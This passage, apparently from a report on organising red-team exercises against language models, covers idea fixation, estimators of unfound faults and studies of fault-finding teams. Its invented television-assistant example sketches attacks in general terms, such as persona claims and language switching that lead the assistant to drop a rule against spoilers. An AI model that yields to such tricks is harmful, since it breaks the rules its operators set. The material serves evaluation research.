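Failed searches for ideas also affect how long people continue and how much they enjoy the task, according to Nijstad and Stroebe. When one group member runs out of ideas, another can usually keep going. De Jonge, Rietzschel and Van Yperen (2018) explain in *Stimulated by Novelty?* that group members therefore experience fewer failures and attribute this to the stimulating effect of one another's ideas. This would help explain why groups overrate their productivity. It might also be a real benefit in a long exercise, if a tester working alone would otherwise give up after a few minutes without ideas.

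### Staying close to examples

In 1991, in the first experiments on fixation in design, Jansson and Smith asked designers to work individually on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* recounts that half of them saw a picture of an example design before they started, while the other half received only the problem.

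Designers who saw deliberately flawed examples tended to repeat the examples' key features, even when the instructions prohibited those features. The flaws make this result more convincing, because designers might sensibly copy a good feature but have little reason to copy one that breaks the rules of the task. Both novices and experts showed the effect.

There is some dispute about whether the designers unconsciously conformed to the example or the example simply made similar ideas more likely to come to mind. The second explanation fits SIAM better. If that explanation is right, telling testers to ignore a sample attack will not help much, because reading it has already activated the related knowledge. Giving them a different cue would be more useful.

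Other people's ideas could cause fixation, as a picture can. Larey and Paulus found in 1999 that interacting groups drew on fewer categories of ideas than nominal groups. This finding is hard to interpret by itself because interacting groups also produce fewer ideas, and a shorter list usually covers fewer categories even if nobody is fixated.

*Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes three experiments that Kohn and Smith reported in 2011. Undergraduates spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. In the first experiment, half of them could read the ideas of three other people in a chat window, and the rest worked alone. Nobody had to wait for a turn to speak, yet the pooled ideas of people who worked alone were still more numerous and covered more categories than those of the chat groups.

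In the second experiment, each participant shared the chat window with one partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner contributed between one and 20 typical ideas from the most common categories in the first experiment, such as food and transport. Participants who saw many of these ideas explored fewer categories, and their own ideas were less novel. They seldom explored the uncommon categories that the partner had not mentioned. Their total number of ideas did not change significantly, so they must have had more ideas per category.

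This is good evidence of fixation because the experimenters controlled what people saw and the number of ideas stayed about the same. An organiser who looked only at the number of attacks would therefore miss the fixation.

The third experiment tested whether a break helps. Participants saw typical ideas only during the first half of the session. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas and explored 57% more categories in the second half than those who carried on without a break. A break made no difference to people who had not seen the typical ideas, so the benefit did not come simply from rest. The percentages warrant some caution because Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, describes the findings on breaks as mixed.

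### When other people's ideas help

Kohn and Smith's partner supplied only typical ideas from common categories. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, instead varied the range of ideas that participants saw while they worked. Some saw ideas from many categories and others saw ideas from only a few. Both sets of participants produced about the same number of ideas, according to Rietzschel. Those who saw the narrow set covered fewer categories but had more ideas in each.

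People who saw other people's ideas also moved to new categories faster than people who saw none. This fits SIAM well, because finding a new cue takes time and somebody else's idea can serve as one. The ideas in both of these conditions came from other people, so contact with others does not by itself lead to fixation, and the range of ideas people see also matters.

Dugosh, Paulus, Roland and Yang found in 2000 that exposure to other people's ideas can help people produce more of their own, both during the exposure and afterwards. In two of their experiments, participants listened to recorded ideas while thinking of their own, and in a third they exchanged ideas by computer. How much they gained depended on how many ideas they received and how they attended to them. The benefit after exposure is relevant to red-teaming because testers could study a varied set of attacks together and then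 work separately.

In a later experiment with 160 people, *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, Dugosh and Paulus showed participants either many or few ideas, which were either common or unusual. Participants generated more ideas of their own when they saw many ideas and when the ideas they saw were common. This is compatible with Kohn and Smith's finding that participants who saw common ideas became less original, because it concerns the number of ideas rather than their originality. A familiar idea is easy to connect with what a person already knows, so it can prompt many further ideas without prompting unusual ones. Common examples might therefore help a red team produce more attacks of known kinds, but might not help it find new kinds.

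### Variety, timing and attention

Of the explanations for the conflicting results, the range of the shared ideas has the clearest support. *Directed Diversity* (2021), a study of idea generation by online crowds, applies this to the prompts that workers receive. It uses software to measure how much the prompts differ in meaning, then gives workers a varied set so that they don't settle on a few narrow ideas.

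Variety can also mean that the people sharing ideas think differently. In *From semantic memory to collective creativity* (2026), simulated agents explored a network of concepts, received associations from a partner and explored again. Over 4,998 exchanges, agents gained fewer new concepts when their first ideas overlapped more with their partner's. The simulation supports the case for mixing people with different knowledge, but it is a poor test of fixation because a partner's ideas could only add links to an agent's network. Real people may abandon a good line of thought when they hear somebody else's.

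Timing should matter as well. An idea that arrives during a run competes with knowledge that is still producing results, while one that arrives after the run has ended supplies the cue the person needs. This would fit the earlier finding that electronic groups overtook nominal groups late in a session. It also suggests that a sample attack in the instructions comes too early, before testers have had any ideas of their own. But none of the experiments above tested the effect of giving the same ideas to some people early and to others late, so the evidence for timing is less direct than for variety.

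In *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, Brown and Paulus use computer simulations of associative memory to suggest that groups could reach ideas that people are less likely to think of alone. They recommend exchanging ideas in writing or by computer, mixing people with different knowledge, and alternating between solitary and group work.

Other people's ideas can have little effect if nobody pays attention to them. In the experiment with 160 people, those who remembered more of the ideas also generated more of their own. Good memory or greater effort could explain both, but attention also made a difference in the experiments in 2000. A competition's chat channel full of attacks may do little for entrants who never read it. But if every attack in the channel is of the same kind, the entrants who read it most carefully may become the most fixated on that kind.

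*Formulating or Fixating* (2024) reports that the effects of examples on problem solving vary with the design of the interface that presents them. Sample attacks that an organiser tests in one layout may therefore have a different effect in another.

It is much less clear whether unusual ideas are better than common ones. De Jonge and colleagues list experiments on both sides. Agogué and colleagues found that unusual examples led to more original solutions than common ones, and Perttula and Sipilä found that common examples caused more fixation. But Connolly and colleagues were surprised to find that common ideas stimulated more novel ones. Even Kohn and Smith's results are mixed, since people who saw ideas from a few common categories had more novel ideas than people who saw novel categories.

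De Jonge and colleagues suggest that the effect of other people's ideas depends partly on the person who sees them. In their three experiments, novel ideas were more stimulating for people with a low need for structure or a high need for autonomy. *The effects of individual cognitive ability and idea stimulation* (2006) reports that high-quality ideas from others improved the performance of people with high cognitive ability and low-quality ideas reduced it, while people with low cognitive ability did poorly in either case. If this holds for red-teaming, seeing many weak attacks would most harm the performance of testers with high cognitive ability.

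### One sample attack or three

In this invented example, six testers each write six attacks on the television assistant. Three of them first see the same sample attack, which asks about an actor's career. The other three each see a different sample, one about an actor's career, one about the titles of later episodes, and one about switching to Spanish. All six testers are equally fixated, and each writes five attacks like the sample they saw. In the sixth, each tester pretends to have seen the whole series, an obvious attack that needs no sample.

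| Kind of attack | Testers who saw the same sample | Testers who saw different samples |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about an actor's career | 15 | 5 |
| Asks about the titles of later episodes | 0 | 5 |
| Switches to Spanish | 0 | 5 |
| Pretends to have seen the whole series | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Each tester tried only two kinds of attack, whichever sample they saw. Testers who all saw the same sample covered two kinds together, while those who saw different samples covered four. An organiser can therefore get a varied set of attacks from people who each try only a few kinds, as long as they don't all try the same ones.

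The last kind of attack is equally common on both sides because different samples don't stop people from having the same obvious ideas. Rietzschel saw this when psychology students suggested improvements to their own department's teaching. They apparently had much the same complaints, so many of their ideas were similar. Testers who have all read about the same famous attack might likewise start with it, even if they never talk to each other.

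Covering more kinds of attack is not always better. If the assistant fails only on the tenth question about actors, the testers who shared a sample could find that fault, while the others would stop too early to reach it. Exploring one kind of attack at length may also lead to more original ideas, because people use up the conventional ones first. Manske and Davis found in 1968 that participants' ideas became more original over time.

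Rietzschel tested this possibility by asking 93 students for ways to improve or maintain their health, after some had answered questions about nutrition, hygiene or sport. The questions were meant to bring to mind knowledge of one part of the topic without supplying any solutions. They did not change the total number of ideas, which averaged about 17 per person. Stroebe and colleagues concluded from this line of research that exploring a category deeply leads to more original ideas. A red team may therefore find an unusual fault late in a series of attacks that looks repetitive.

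An organiser can encourage both depth and variety by dividing up the topic. Rietzschel cites a 1996 experiment by Dennis, Valacich and colleagues in which people who worked through parts of a problem one after another produced more ideas, and more good ones, than people who tackled the whole problem at once. Coskun, Paulus and colleagues found in 2000 that dividing a problem raised output in both interacting and nominal groups. In the television example, every tester could spend ten minutes on actors, ten on episode titles and ten on other languages. This would give them new cues before they ran out of ideas, but only for the parts of the problem that the organiser had listed.

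## The mathematics of coverage and overlap among testers

An extra tester increases coverage only by finding a fault that nobody else has found. How often that happens depends on how hard the remaining faults are to find and how much the new tester resembles the others. A short formula gives a first estimate, but it can be badly wrong when some faults are much harder to find than others.

### The coverage formula

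Suppose each tester has the same chance, p, of finding a particular fault, and the testers work independently. One tester misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is the same for every fault, this is also the share of all faults that the group should find on average.

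Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, applied this formula to usability testing, which looks for the places where a product confuses people. They fitted it to data from 11 studies, some with ordinary users and some with evaluators who inspected the product. The average value of p was 0.31. At that rate, one tester would find 31% of the problems, two 52%, five 84% and ten 98%, so the second five would add far less than the first five.

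Individual studies varied widely around the 31% average. In one, p was 0.12, so five testers would find 47% of the problems, and in another it was 0.58, so they would find 99%. Nielsen and Landauer expected p to depend on the testers' skill, the method and how polished the product already was. An organiser therefore can't assume that 31% applies to a language model, especially one that red teams have already tested.

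Organizers can estimate p from the exercise's own results. Suppose the average tester finds six faults and the average pair finds ten distinct faults between them. The second tester adds four new faults, so two of that tester's six, or one third, had already been found. This suggests that p is about one third, and if the first tester's six faults are a third of the total, there are about 18 in all. Such estimates are unstable with few testers. In the usability data, their standard deviation was 21% of the observed total with four testers and 5% with ten.

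### When some faults are harder to find

The formula overestimates coverage when some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of a model's faults are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.02. Five testers will find about 97% of the easy faults but only 10% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. Using the average p of 0.26 in the formula would give 78% instead. Reaching 78% would take about 40 testers, because almost all the remaining faults are hard.

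Using the average chance of finding a fault overestimates coverage whenever some faults are easier to find than others and there is more than one tester. Easy faults raise the average, but finding them again adds no coverage.

Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems were easier to find than others, but argued that a single rate would still work because adding independent random processes together produces another process of the same type. This is true of the total number of times people run into problems, but not of the number of different problems they find, which is what the formula predicts.

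Their curves still fitted most of the data closely, but one study suggests that differences in how hard problems were to find mattered. Fifteen people tested an office system and found 145 problems, of which 76 were each found by only one person. The fitted model, with 166 problems in total and p = 0.12, predicts only about 50 such problems. The excess suggests that many problems were much harder to find than average, and that the true total may have been well above 166.

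### Estimating what nobody has found

Statisticians have developed ways to estimate how many faults remain unfound without assuming that every fault is equally easy to find. Many probably remain if most of the known faults have been found only once, and few if testers keep finding the same ones.

Suppose 40 successful attacks on the television assistant reveal ten faults. Four of these faults account for 32 attacks, two appear twice each and four appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

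chance that the next successful attack reveals a new fault ≈ faults seen once ÷ successful attacks

Here that is 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. This works because each of the 40 attacks can be treated in turn as the "next" one, by setting it aside and checking whether the other 39 already reveal the same fault. For 36 of the attacks they do, and for four they don't, so the "next" attack reveals a new fault four times out of 40.

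Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, checked the estimate on simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 encounters with bugs, the estimate averaged 8.1%, and the true chance of meeting a new bug averaged 7.7%. They call the estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. But in samples of 25 encounters, it was too low 47% of the time, so a single exercise could easily underestimate the risk.

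A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guaranteed margin of error for independent samples. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 observations but 83 points for 40. These are worst-case margins, and the actual error is usually much smaller, but 40 successful attacks are still too few for a precise estimate.

The estimate also applies only to further attacks of the same kind by the same kind of tester. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply it to reports from ordinary users because they want to know how many will run into a new bug. They point out that ten defects in an obscure menu would affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Red-teamers deliberately try unusual things, so their results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user will encounter.

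An organiser may also want to know how many faults remain. The Chao1 estimate uses f1, the number of faults seen once, and f2, the number seen twice:

estimated total = faults observed + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

In the example, this is 10 + 4² ÷ (2 × 2), or 14. The testers have thus found about 71% of the faults, but because the missing faults are rare, a new successful attack has a 90% chance of revealing a fault they already know about.

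Chao1 is accurate when all faults are equally common and there are many observations. When some faults are rarer than others, it tends to underestimate the total. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, therefore treats the estimated number of unseen items as a minimum and the estimated coverage as a maximum. Allowing for chance, the testers in the example have found at most about 71% of the faults.

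*Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses Chao1 for a catalogue of Gregorian chant because a low estimate is less likely to exaggerate the value of further cataloguing. For a red team, a low estimate is more dangerous than a high one because it could lead the organiser to stop too early.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a simpler conversion, which divides the number of observed types by one minus the Good–Turing estimate. Here that is 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 types. This estimate would be reasonable if the unseen faults were as common as the observed ones, which is unlikely after 40 attacks. Many other estimators exist. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) examines 12 of them for fuzzing, in which a program tests software with automatically generated inputs.

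Capture–recapture, a third approach, compares two separate searches. Biologists use it to count fish by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 12 faults, another finds ten, and six are on both lists, then the first team found 60% of the second team's faults. If that is also its share of all faults, the total is:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

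The teams have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. This calculation needs separate lists because it depends on how much they overlap. An interacting group that writes down each fault only once loses that information. Members of a nominal group work alone, so they produce separate lists automatically.

### Copying makes an exercise look complete

All of these estimates treat repetition as evidence that testers are running out of faults to find, but testers also repeat attacks because they copy one another.

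In the example with 40 successful attacks, suppose someone posts the four attacks that each revealed a fault nobody else had found, and four other testers each successfully copy a different one. There are now 44 successes, and no fault appears exactly once. The copies reveal no new faults, but they lower the Good–Turing estimate from 10% to zero and the Chao1 estimate from 14 faults to ten, which makes the exercise look complete.

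Copying has a similar effect on capture–recapture. Suppose the second team reads the first team's reports and again finds ten faults, but nine of them are now among the 12 the first team found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 13, which is also the number of different faults the teams have found. If there are really 20, they have found only 65% of them.

Overlap can mislead in the same way even when testers never communicate, because they may have read about the same famous attack or because some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 faults, and each tester has a 50% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 2% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. Two independent testers will find about 26 faults each and share about 12.5. Capture–recapture gives an estimated total of 54, which is close to the number of easy faults and leaves out nearly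 all the hard ones.

The television exercise, with 1,000 successful attacks and five known faults, is an extreme case. None of the five appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero and the Chao1 estimate of the total is five. However, the developers had planted 20 faults. The same crowd might well keep finding only those five, as the Good–Turing estimate implies, but the assistant would still have others.

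Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If one team tests only English and the other only Spanish, they may find no faults in common, and capture–recapture will fail because it divides by the number of shared faults. An organiser who wants both variety and an estimate could give testers separate topics for most of the session and one shared topic, although the estimate would apply only to that topic.

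Counting people instead of attacks also helps. One tester who repeats a trick 300 times provides little evidence about what others would find, and in large crowds a few workers often write many of the attacks. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains that a related estimate, Chao2, allows each observation to contain several types and ignores repeats within it. If each tester's whole report is one observation, f1 and f2 become the numbers of faults that exactly one and exactly two testers found. Testers who repeat themselves then no longer distort the estimate, though testers who copy each other still can.

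### Deciding which attacks are the same

To count repeated attacks, researchers must first decide when two attacks are the same. A person can read the attacks and sort them into categories. A program can compare their words or their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings are close together. The program can then measure the average distance between attacks or group nearby ones into clusters.

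These methods can group the same questions differently. Suppose three testers ask the television assistant whether a character is worth getting attached to. Two ask in English, with slightly different wording, and the third asks in Spanish. Comparing words separates the Spanish question from the others, while a multilingual embedding may group all three together. If the assistant reveals the ending only in Spanish, the embedding would then group the one attack that exposes a fault with two that don't.

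Prompts that look different may also expose the same weakness. For example, one tester claims to have finished the series, another claims to have written it, and the assistant drops its rule for both. Analysts should therefore compare descriptions of what went wrong to measure variety in findings, and compare prompts to learn whether testers are thinking alike.

The choice of summary figure also matters. Measured by the average distance between attacks, a set with two kinds of attack can be more varied than a set with ten. Suppose ten attacks form two clusters of five, with a distance of 1 between the clusters and 0 within them. The average distance between two attacks is 0.56. If the ten attacks are instead of ten different kinds, each 0.5 from all the others, the average is 0.5.

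Counting categories avoids that problem but does not show how evenly the attacks are spread. The chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to the same category measures this. For the 1,000 successes in the television example, that chance is about 46%, but it would be 20% if the five faults were equally common.

Estimates of how many faults remain undiscovered are particularly sensitive to these decisions, because they depend on the rarest categories. In the example with 40 attacks, suppose an analyst decides that two attacks first counted as the same fault reveal different ones. There are now 11 faults, including six seen once and one seen twice. Reclassifying one attack more than doubles the Chao1 estimate of the total, from 14 to 11 + 6² ÷ 2 = 29.

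*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes a related problem with grouping text by wording. Paraphrases count as separate items, which increases the number of items seen once and makes the chance of finding something new look too high. If testers keep rewording one attack, they may seem to have much more to find when attacks are grouped by wording, but to have finished when attacks are grouped by meaning.

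### How often people repeat an idea

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often people repeat one another's ideas when they work separately. They collected 1,368 ideas from five university classes on innovation or product development. Students typically submitted five ideas each, without seeing one another's. Two classes, a year apart, had the same topic, and the other three each had a different one.

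Kornish and Ulrich gave each rater a list of about 80 ideas, because comparing every pair of ideas would have taken raters thousands of hours. They asked each rater to group similar ideas and then, within each group, to identify ideas that were identical or nearly so. They counted a pair as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw it agreed. By this standard, between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each class were distinct. When they required only half to agree, the range was 69% to 87%.

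Kornish and Ulrich also had to deal with chains of resemblance, in which one idea matches a second and the second matches a third, even though the first and third have little in common. One such chain connected a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. They therefore treated a group of ideas as one idea only if every idea in the group matched every other.

Using a version of capture–recapture, they then estimated how many ideas similar students could have produced in total. The results for 311 ideas about classroom technology show how much depends on the definition of sameness:

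| Ideas count as the same if they | Different ideas found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are nearly identical | 271 | 1,192 | 23% |
| Meet the same specific need | 99 | 116 | 85% |
| Belong to the same general category | 62 | 69 | 90% |

The students had explored most of the general categories but less than a quarter of the individual ideas. A red team could likewise have at least one finding in nearly every category of harm but miss most of the ways to produce each harm. A coverage figure is therefore very hard to interpret unless the report describes the categories used.

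The low rate of exact repetition among the students may not carry over to red-teaming, because they had broad topics and never found out which ideas worked. Entrants in the Arena competition of spring 2025 could see what succeeded, and averaged 64 successes for each combination of behaviour and model. The students' narrowest topic, classroom technology, produced the most repetition, so testers who share a narrow target will probably overlap more than those who share a broad one.

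### Estimates for language models

Researchers have begun applying these methods to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses them to estimate how many theorems models have learned. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation from situations a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too few times to handle reliably.

A developer who checks an ordinary estimate of the chance of a new failure after every session, and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, may stop when the estimate is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the chance of a new failure that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

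The method resembles a series of bets that new failures have become rare. If new failures are still common, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and a gambler rarely wins a large sum on such bets. Large winnings are therefore evidence that new failures are rare. Some bets start later than others, so that the many new failures early in testing don't wipe out all the winnings.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of people using coding agents. A language model described the failures, and a program clustered the descriptions into 538 types. They drew sessions at random and stopped when the upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure fell below 10%. This took 3,045 sessions on average when every session had a correct label. Using automatic labels for most sessions reduced the number of verified labels to 896 but increased the sessions to 8,943.

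These sessions represented ordinary use, and each was drawn independently from the same collection. Red-teamers, by contrast, learn from earlier attempts, concentrate on promising tricks and copy one another. Li and colleagues can adjust when the mix of tasks tested differs from the mix users will bring, but only if the developer knows how the two differ. That would be difficult to establish for a crowd of people inventing attacks.

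It is also unclear how quickly new kinds of failure run out. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reports that a small number of recurring patterns account for most language-model failures. It proposes, as an assumption that still needs testing, that within one area of use the number of known patterns grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, so each doubling of failures would add about the same number of patterns. If this is right, a red team would have to keep doubling its work to find new patterns at a steady rate.

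### Different testers or better testers

The coverage formula can also show when recruiting testers with different strengths makes more sense than recruiting the best ones. Suppose ten specialists each have a 50% chance of finding any given fault in one half of a model's faults and no chance of finding those in the other half. Together they will find about 50% of all faults. Replacing five of them with weaker testers, who each have a 20% chance of finding any given fault in the second half and no chance in the first, raises coverage to 82%.

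Each newcomer alone would find only 10% of the faults, compared with 25% for a specialist. If the newcomers' chance of finding a neglected fault were 2% instead of 20%, coverage would rise only to 53%, and if it were zero, coverage would fall slightly. So different testers help only when they can find faults that the others miss.

Nielsen (2000) gives similar advice for usability tests with distinct groups of users. He recommends testing three or four people from each group if there are two groups, and three from each if there are more, because the groups run into some of the same problems.

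Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) presents a computer simulation and a theorem in which a randomly chosen team beats a team of the best individual performers.

The theorem concerns a search for the single best answer to a problem. Each problem-solver is a fixed rule that takes an answer and either improves it or leaves it alone. Team members take turns, each starting from the answer the last one reached, until nobody can improve it. Every solver sometimes gets stuck, but for every answer except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it. One solver is better on average than any other, and there are unlimited copies of each solver.

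*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four answers, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best solver can move from 1/4 to 1/2 and from 3/4 to 1, but gets stuck at 1/2. A weaker solver can only move from 1/2 to 3/4. Starting from 1/4, any number of copies of the best solver will stop at 1/2, but the two different solvers together will reach 1.

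A large random team will almost certainly include every type of solver, and a team that does will always find the best answer. If the pool is large enough, the team of top performers will consist entirely of copies of the best solver, so it will sometimes get stuck. The rest of the proof uses probability theory to choose the sizes of the team and the pool.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. In her example, each roll of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will probably include all six, while the best 50 from 10,000 rolls will probably all be copies of the same solver. People are not copies, and ten people painting a house would divide up the walls. She also showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the extra condition that no two answers have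 the same value.

She reproduced the simulation's result but found that teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable. According to Grim, Singer and colleagues in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Page showed in 2015 that the missing condition is easy to work around, and some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

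Romaniega answered the defenders by listing ten assumptions and showing that the result can fail without some of the technical ones. He also proved an alternative theorem, without copies, in which ability beats diversity. The defenders' replies show that the original theorem is mathematically sound, but it is still a poor guide to recruiting people because a team of identical top performers is an artificial comparison.

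The simulation is more informative because it doesn't depend on enormous teams of copies. Grim and colleagues repeated it with solvers searching a ring of 2,000 answers of random value. Each solver had three step lengths and moved forward whenever one of them led to a better answer. Teams of nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.82, while teams of the nine best reached 92.53. The random teams did better in 97.6% of 1,000 trials.

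However, the best solvers on one ring were no better than others on the next. Grim and colleagues argued that these solvers were lucky rather than expert, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. When they gave neighbouring answers similar values, success on one problem began to predict success on another, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse ones. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also concluded that the models cannot establish when diversity beats ability.

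This makes it important for red teams to know whether skill transfers from one model to another. It sometimes does. The competition entrants studied by Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked across several model families, which favours including skilled attackers. But a red team usually wants to find many faults rather than one best answer, and the coverage formula gives a more direct reason to add people who find different faults.

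### When repetition is useful

Repeating an attack wastes effort if the only aim is to find new faults, but it can help developers judge known ones. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a fault seen once may be hard to reproduce. If a second tester copies the attack and it works again, developers have better evidence that the fault is real.

If 20 of 50 testers find a fault without seeing one another's work, ordinary users are more likely to run into it than if only one tester had found it. If the 20 had instead copied the attack from a chat channel, their results would show only that it works for other people. Organisers can tell these cases apart by recording which attacks each tester had already seen.

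Kornish and Ulrich found some evidence that common ideas can be valuable too. They ran ten comparisons between how students rated each idea and how many similar ideas there were. In five, students rated ideas significantly higher when there were more ideas like them, and in none did they rate such ideas significantly lower. A common idea may address a need that many people share, just as a fault that many testers find may affect many users.

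Independently worded attacks on the same fault also help developers check a fix, because a fix based on one prompt may block that wording without correcting the fault.

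## Studies of teams that search for faults in other fields

Searching for faults is more like red-teaming than listing uses for a brick is. A fault in a computer program exists before anyone looks for it, other people can check that it is real, and an analyst can count how many searchers found it. Researchers have studied programmers who inspect one another's work, usability specialists who evaluate products, and hackers who look for security holes for money.

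### Whether software reviewers need to meet

In a traditional software inspection, each reviewer first reads a document or piece of code alone. The team then meets to go through it together, and the author fixes the faults. Many developers considered the meeting essential because they expected discussion to reveal faults that no reviewer would find alone.

In 1993, Lawrence Votta examined 20 design inspections at AT&T. On average, about 5% of the faults first came up at the meeting, and reviewers had found the rest beforehand, according to McCarthy, Porter and colleagues in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. A later study of more than 100 code inspections at the same company found an average of 33%. Many of those meetings turned up no new faults, while some turned up as many as 80% of an inspection's faults.

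When McCarthy and colleagues asked developers how they worked, some said they searched hard for faults before the meeting, while others said they only familiarised themselves with the code and left the search for the meeting itself. If reviewers haven't searched beforehand, their meeting will find many faults, but only because nobody has looked for them yet. In field notes covering 40% of the code inspections, only 30% of the faults found at meetings came up during or just after a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others because they were looking at the code a second time, which they could have done alone.

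To test this, the researchers ran an experiment in 1995 with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The teams inspected two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control, which contained 42 and 26 known faults respectively. Each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours.

| First session | Second session | Average share of known faults found |
|---|---|---|
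| Read alone without recording faults | Meet to find faults | 19% |
| Search alone | Meet to collect faults and find more | 23% |
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |

The teams in the last row were nominal groups, so the researchers pooled their members' lists. For example, the members of one team listed a total of 16 faults for the cruise control, 11 of them distinct.

The averages probably exaggerate the advantage of working alone, because four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, on which teams did better whatever their method. Working alone still did better on each document, by 47% to 38% and 29% on the water-level monitor and by 42% to 15% and 23% on the cruise control. However, there were only 13 inspections, and three of those six figures come from a single inspection each.

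Later evidence strengthens this result. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, reports that 27 professional developers also found more faults without meetings. Teams did equally well in the first session, but in the second, teams whose members searched alone again were more productive than teams that met. The slides also mention a case study of 3,000 industrial inspections, in which those without meetings were as effective as those with them.

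Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran a separate experiment with 24 groups of three. Groups spent significantly more effort when they met but did not find significantly more faults. Porter and Johnson (1998), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, then reanalysed both experiments within a common framework and found that the results were similar in many ways.

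Meetings might still be worthwhile if they revealed kinds of fault that people miss when working alone, but Porter's experiments gave little evidence of this. For five of the 42 faults, inspections with meetings had a higher detection rate than inspections without meetings. Only one of these differences was statistically significant, and with so many comparisons, it could easily be due to chance.

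### Removing false alarms

Meetings helped reviewers discard false positives, which are reported faults that turn out not to be real. Inspections without meetings produced the most false positives in Porter's experiments, and meetings significantly reduced them in Johnson and Tjahjono's. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection*, a thesis based on two experiments with COBOL code, reports the same benefit. The groups in these experiments found more real faults than the average individual, but not more than nominal groups.

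Earlier experiments found that groups were poor at picking their best ideas. Recognising a false alarm may be easier because reviewers can check a reported fault against the document, but they can't check how well an imaginary product would sell.

Teams can also lose real faults in meetings. In the 1995 experiment, teams whose members had searched alone left about 5% of the members' findings out of the final report. Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl blame such losses on ineffective meeting techniques and developed software to support the discussion.

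These results suggest that red-team members should search alone, then meet to check their findings. Diehl and Stroebe recommended a similar order for brainstorming, but the inspection studies are better evidence for red-teaming because they counted real faults. The inspection studies also suggest that who the testers are matters more than how they meet. In a study of 88 inspections at Lucent over 18 months, two reviewers found more faults than one, but four found no more than two. *A Family of Empirical Studies* reports that the number of reviewers and teams explained about 2% of the variation in faults found, while differences in the code and the reviewers explained about 50%.

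Reviewers' instructions also affected how many faults they found. In experiments with 48 students and 21 professionals, some reviewers followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. They found more faults of that class than reviewers who used a general checklist or their own judgement, and just as many of other kinds. This supports giving each red-teamer a different kind of fault to look for, provided that the instructions explain how to search and don't just name a topic.

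### Evaluators who find different problems

Usability specialists who evaluate the same product often report very different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. They usually measure it by dividing the number of problems that two evaluators both found by the number that at least one of them found. If one evaluator finds 10 problems and another finds 8, with 6 in common, they have found 12 different problems and their agreement is 50%.

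Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003, first published in 2001) reviewed 11 studies of three common evaluation methods. Average agreement between two evaluators using the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%.

Low agreement does not necessarily mean that evaluators think differently. If each independently finds a share p of equally easy problems, they will both find p² of them, and at least one will find 2p − p². Their expected agreement is therefore roughly:

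p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)

Two evaluators who each find half of the problems will agree on only a third of the problems they report between them. To reach 65% agreement, each would have to find about 79% of the problems. Much of the evaluator effect could therefore arise because each evaluator misses many problems.

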